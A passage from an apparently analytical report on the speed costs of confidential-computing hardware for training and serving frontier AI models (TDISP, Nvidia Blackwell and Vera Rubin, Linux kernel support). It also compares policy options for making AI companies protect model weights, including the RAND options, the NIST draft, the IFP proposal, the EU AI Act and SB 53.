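| Restore 1.1 gibibytes of cached prompt (transfer only) | 105 ms | 21 ms |
| Send that prompt to a GPU on another server | 236 ms | 24 ms |
| One training step of a 41-billion-parameter model on many servers, if the GPUs wait for the gradients | 17.9 s | 16.2 s |

The last row matters most for frontier training. An unprotected step takes about 14 seconds, so the direct path would cut the slowdown factor from 1.28 to 1.16.

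Data can go straight from GPU memory to the network only if the network card also supports TDISP and the drivers set up a trusted path between the two devices. The card's encryption circuits could then protect the data on the network, because the data would no longer pass through memory that the host can read.

TDISP could also speed up ordinary serving. Yin and Wang explain that copies block the CPU because the driver can't return until it has set up the bounce buffer. Without that buffer, copies could overlap with computing again. But software patches already recover most of this loss, so operators who run unpatched software would gain the most. Kernel submissions might improve less. Verma and Drean found that most of the delay added to these submissions came from preparation before the encryption, and TDISP may not remove that preparation.

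TDISP wouldn't change the overhead of encrypting NVLink traffic, because that traffic doesn't cross PCIe. It also wouldn't restore multicast, because the NVLink switches would still receive only encrypted values.

Accepting a device also reduces security, because the virtual machine has to trust the device's firmware. Guo and Tomlinson list network cards and GPUs among the components whose firmware attackers can alter. Such changes can survive reinstalling the operating system. With bounce buffers, a compromised network card has access only to encrypted data.

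### What works today

Nvidia markets Blackwell as the first GPU capable of this kind of direct exchange, but the Blackwell servers that Yin and Wang tested in 2026 still used bounce buffers. They left TDISP and direct network transfers to future work. Direct exchange needs support in the CPU, the device, the host's operating system, the virtual machine and the drivers. If any of these lacks support, the system must keep using the slower bounce buffers.

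Linux support was still incomplete in early 2026. The goal for version 6.19 was to add link encryption but not the ability to assign a device to a confidential virtual machine, according to a developer's message on the Linux news site LWN. The kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* added link encryption for AMD and only a skeleton of the commands that TDISP needs.

Kardashevskiy's patches of February 2026 covered the next stage, in which the host locks a device and the virtual machine accepts it. The stage after that was to add direct access to private memory. Intel was about one stage behind. In March, Xu (2026) posted *PCI/TSM*, a set of 31 patches for Intel's link encryption. *[PATCH v10 06/25] coco/tdx-host* describes its new code as something that will help enable TDX Connect.

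Later kernels may have gone further, and a cloud provider can add unfinished patches to its own version of Linux. Most operators will probably wait for standard releases that Nvidia supports.

### What Nvidia promises for Vera Rubin

On its product page, NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a single security domain with "near-native performance". The company called it the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment" in a press briefing, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. The system has entered production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle among the first adopters.

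Nvidia gives no benchmark for the speed claim and notes that results depend on the workload, platform and configuration. Most results in the B300 test that Nvidia published fell short of the advertised 98%.

Still, a larger rack should reduce one of the worst costs even if each GPU's path to the network stays slow. Take the 41-billion-parameter model again, with each copy split over eight GPUs. On eight-GPU servers, each GPU has to send about 20.5 gigabytes of gradients over the network in every step. A 72-GPU rack holds nine copies of the model, which can first add up their gradients over NVLink. Each GPU then sends only a ninth of the total to other racks:

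20.5 gigabytes / 9 ≈ 2.3 gigabytes

At 10 gigabytes per second, that takes 0.23 seconds instead of 2.05. The exchange inside the rack takes extra time, but NVLink is more than ten times as fast as the path through the CPU.

However, losing multicast could do more harm on a rack this large. A ring all-reduce takes 14 steps on eight GPUs and 142 on 72, while one with multicast takes two steps on either. An operator who splits each layer across the whole rack would therefore lose far more speed than on eight GPUs if Rubin's switches can't add encrypted values. Nvidia's public descriptions don't show whether they can.

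In October 2026, Nvidia also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run protected models on dedicated servers that belong to other companies, according to the Chinese news portal Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer operates and checks the machine, and the server's owner stays outside the protected area. Running without a virtual machine could save time, since virtualization alone slowed training by 13% on average in the *MaLV-OS* tests, but Nvidia hasn't published a speed comparison for this option either.

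### Accelerators that protect themselves

If the accelerator controlled access to its own memory, as Thiergart and colleagues want, the weights would stay safe even if an attacker took over the whole host. Data would arrive encrypted from its source, and only the accelerator would decrypt it. The accelerator would encrypt the results before the host could access them.

Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's AI processors, lets the owner of the model weights avoid having to trust the CPU. The AI processor isolates its own memory, and its firmware checks that tasks run in the approved order. Ascend-CC reports minimal overhead with Llama 2 and Llama 3, but a test of one design on Huawei's chips is weak evidence about the overhead on a large Nvidia cluster.

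Encrypting data on the sending GPU could greatly reduce the overhead of transfers between servers. The network card could carry the data without being able to read it, and the CPUs would have no cryptographic work to do. The GPUs would need dedicated circuits for this, because each would have to encrypt 50 gigabytes per second to fill a 400-gigabit link, and Lee and colleagues found in emulation that training becomes slow when a GPU's general processors do the encryption.

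Thiergart and colleagues suggest instead merging GPU routines into a few large ones, which doesn't need a chip maker's help. As a side effect, this would reduce the number of kernel submissions. Each submission adds 12 microseconds of delay, so going from 185 per step to 20 would cut the added delay from 2.2 milliseconds to 0.24. But the company would have to rewrite and recheck the merged routines whenever the model's design changed, and that work could easily cost more than the GPU time saved.

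### Chips from other makers

Reducing the slowdown from security measures on Nvidia's GPUs helps a company less if it also runs its models on Google's, Amazon's or AMD's chips, which rely on protections elsewhere in the machine. As elsiejang1 points out, the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them.

TDISP may help here because it is an open standard. Kardashevskiy writes that AMD, Intel, Arm and RISC-V developers are building a common foundation for it in Linux. A maker of AI chips that adopts the standard could use much of that work instead of designing a complete system of its own, as Nvidia did. It would still have to add security circuits and firmware to its chips and protect the links between them.

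### Why buyers have to ask early

Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers can't influence a design once it is finished. TDISP is an example of how slow this can be. The PCIe 6.0 standard dates from 2022, and four years later Linux developers were still working on the stage before direct memory access.

Suppose a new feature takes three years to go from a customer's request to a finished chip. A company that wants it by the end of 2029 has to request it by the end of 2026, before it knows how dangerous its models will be in 2029. If it waits until the need is clear, it may have to choose between protection that slows training and inference and no protection at all.

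Asking a chip maker for a security feature early is a small burden compared with turning the feature on. The customer can leave it off until it is needed, and the chip maker spreads the development cost over every chip it sells. But a chip maker has little reason to give up chip space for a feature only one customer wants. A joint request from several AI companies would be more likely to persuade the chip maker, and the companies could use published standards as a common list of features to request.

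There is already some demand for confidential GPUs. NVIDIA lists Apple as a customer, and says that Dell and SpaceXAI use them to protect model weights on customers' own premises. Protecting weights there lets a developer sell to customers who won't send their data to a cloud.

### What other hazardous industries did

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines how the United States gets companies in other industries to pay for security. Its cases include nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records and payment cards. It finds that regulators or industry bodies usually stepped in because they thought companies would spend too little on their own. A common rule can weaken the competitive reason to underinvest, as long as each company trusts that its rivals must follow it too.

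The electricity grid's reliability standards are the closest parallel to AI companies' voluntary promises. After a 1965 blackout cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States, the industry set up voluntary standards, which some companies didn't fully follow. The industry's standards body eventually asked for legal powers, and Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. Companies that already pay for security may therefore welcome a binding rule, but getting one can take decades and another disaster.

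Rules also need independent checks. The US Defense Department let contractors certify their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. The health department relied on self-assessment for years, then found widespread violations when it began regular audits. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while reported incidents rose.

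Checking AI companies could be easier in one respect, because there are few of them and confidential hardware can produce signed evidence, called attestation, that a server has its protections on. An auditor could check this evidence without seeing the weights, but would still need another way to find servers that the company hadn't declared.

Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI:

- A law could require every developer of high-risk models to meet security standards, with inspections, government-run test attacks and the power to suspend operations.
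- The government could buy only from developers that meet its standards.
- An industry body could certify companies that volunteer.
- Companies could keep regulating themselves while the government shares intelligence, helps to vet staff and tests their defences.

Mitch and colleagues rate the law highest both for security and for the burden it puts on industry. This ranking is a judgement, because few regulated industries publish data on how secure their companies are. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

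### A voluntary guideline and a national programme

Guo and Tomlinson's voluntary draft guideline for NIST is a much smaller step. It states that AI data centres lack established security standards, and it recommends confidential computing and hardware that checks firmware before it runs. The draft covers only the computing environment, while separate work covers buildings, power and cooling, staff and suppliers.

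The guideline could save money because each company would not have to work out its own list of threats and defences. Guo and Tomlinson argue that building security in from the start also lowers the cost of later repairs. But rivals can ignore the guideline unless a law or government contract makes it binding. Defence contracts already make cybersecurity standards binding.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, has proposed a national effort to make SL5 possible within two to three years. The effort would fund much of the work that no single company has enough reason to fund. Government research agencies would develop confidential computing suited to AI and share some of the government's own technology for protecting against physical tampering. Another programme would improve or rewrite insecure software, reducing the engineering time that is the main burden of memory-safe code.

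The proposal also includes small secure data centres that serve models but don't train them from scratch. This is a sensible place to start, since current confidential GPUs lose the least performance when serving models on one patched server. Full-scale SL5 sites would follow. The government would own them and run them with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

IFP argues that developing these tools wouldn't slow AI progress, because companies could leave them unused until they were needed. The research itself wouldn't, but switching the protections on would still slow training and inference. Public funding would also shift the cost of protecting private assets from companies to taxpayers. The case for it is stronger for research that any chip maker can use than for a data centre that serves a few companies.

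### Legal requirements in Europe and the United States

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't specify which RAND level is adequate or whether GPUs must run in confidential mode. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies.

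California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage serious risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. It doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak security, although customers and investors might then ask why its rivals do more.

| Measure | Makes protection cheaper? | Shares the cost? | Makes rivals pay too? |
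|---|---|---|---|
| Security law for high-risk developers (Mitch and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, within the country |
| Condition of federal contracts (Mitch and colleagues) | No | Partly, through government revenue | Only those that sell to the government |
| Industry certification (Mitch and colleagues) | Slightly, through common rules | Partly | Only members |
| Help with vetting, intelligence and testing (Mitch and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |
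| NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson) | Slightly | Yes, for the analysis | No, unless another rule adopts it |
| National SL5 programme (IFP) | Yes, if the research succeeds | Yes, with taxpayers | No |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Yes, if they sell covered models in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | It makes them disclose their security |

### Compliance costs, rigid rules and rivals abroad

Audits and paperwork burden small companies most. If compliance costs $20 million a year (an invented figure), that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching the requirements to each company's risk and size. But a small company with a dangerous model needs much the same protection as a large one, so some of this disadvantage is hard to avoid without public help.

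Detailed rules can also go out of date. The US government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, while Nvidia moved from unencrypted to encrypted NVLink in one GPU generation. A rule that required confidential mode on every GPU today would push large training runs onto the slow path between servers, even where a company could protect its weights another way. A rule that sets a goal, such as preventing the host's operator from reading the weights, lets companies use better hardware as it becomes available. But companies may then choose weak measures, and auditors need enough expertise to judge them.

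The hardest objection is that a US law could slow American companies while leaving competitors in China free to skip the same protections. At the rate of progress Epoch AI estimates, a 13% longer training step would set a company back about 17 days. If an American company is 180 days ahead (another invented figure), it would lose roughly a tenth of its lead.

But a rival that steals the weights could wipe out the whole lead. Protection therefore preserves more of the lead than it costs, on average, if:

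reduction in the chance of theft × lead > delay from the protection

With a lead of 180 days and a delay of 17, the protection has to make theft about 9 percentage points less likely to justify the delay. The 4-day delay of patched serving would require a reduction of about 2 points, and the 73-day delay of unpatched serving would require 41. Cheaper hardware and better software therefore make a security law easier to defend. The reduction in theft is harder to estimate than the delay, especially against a state that can attack the hardware physically.
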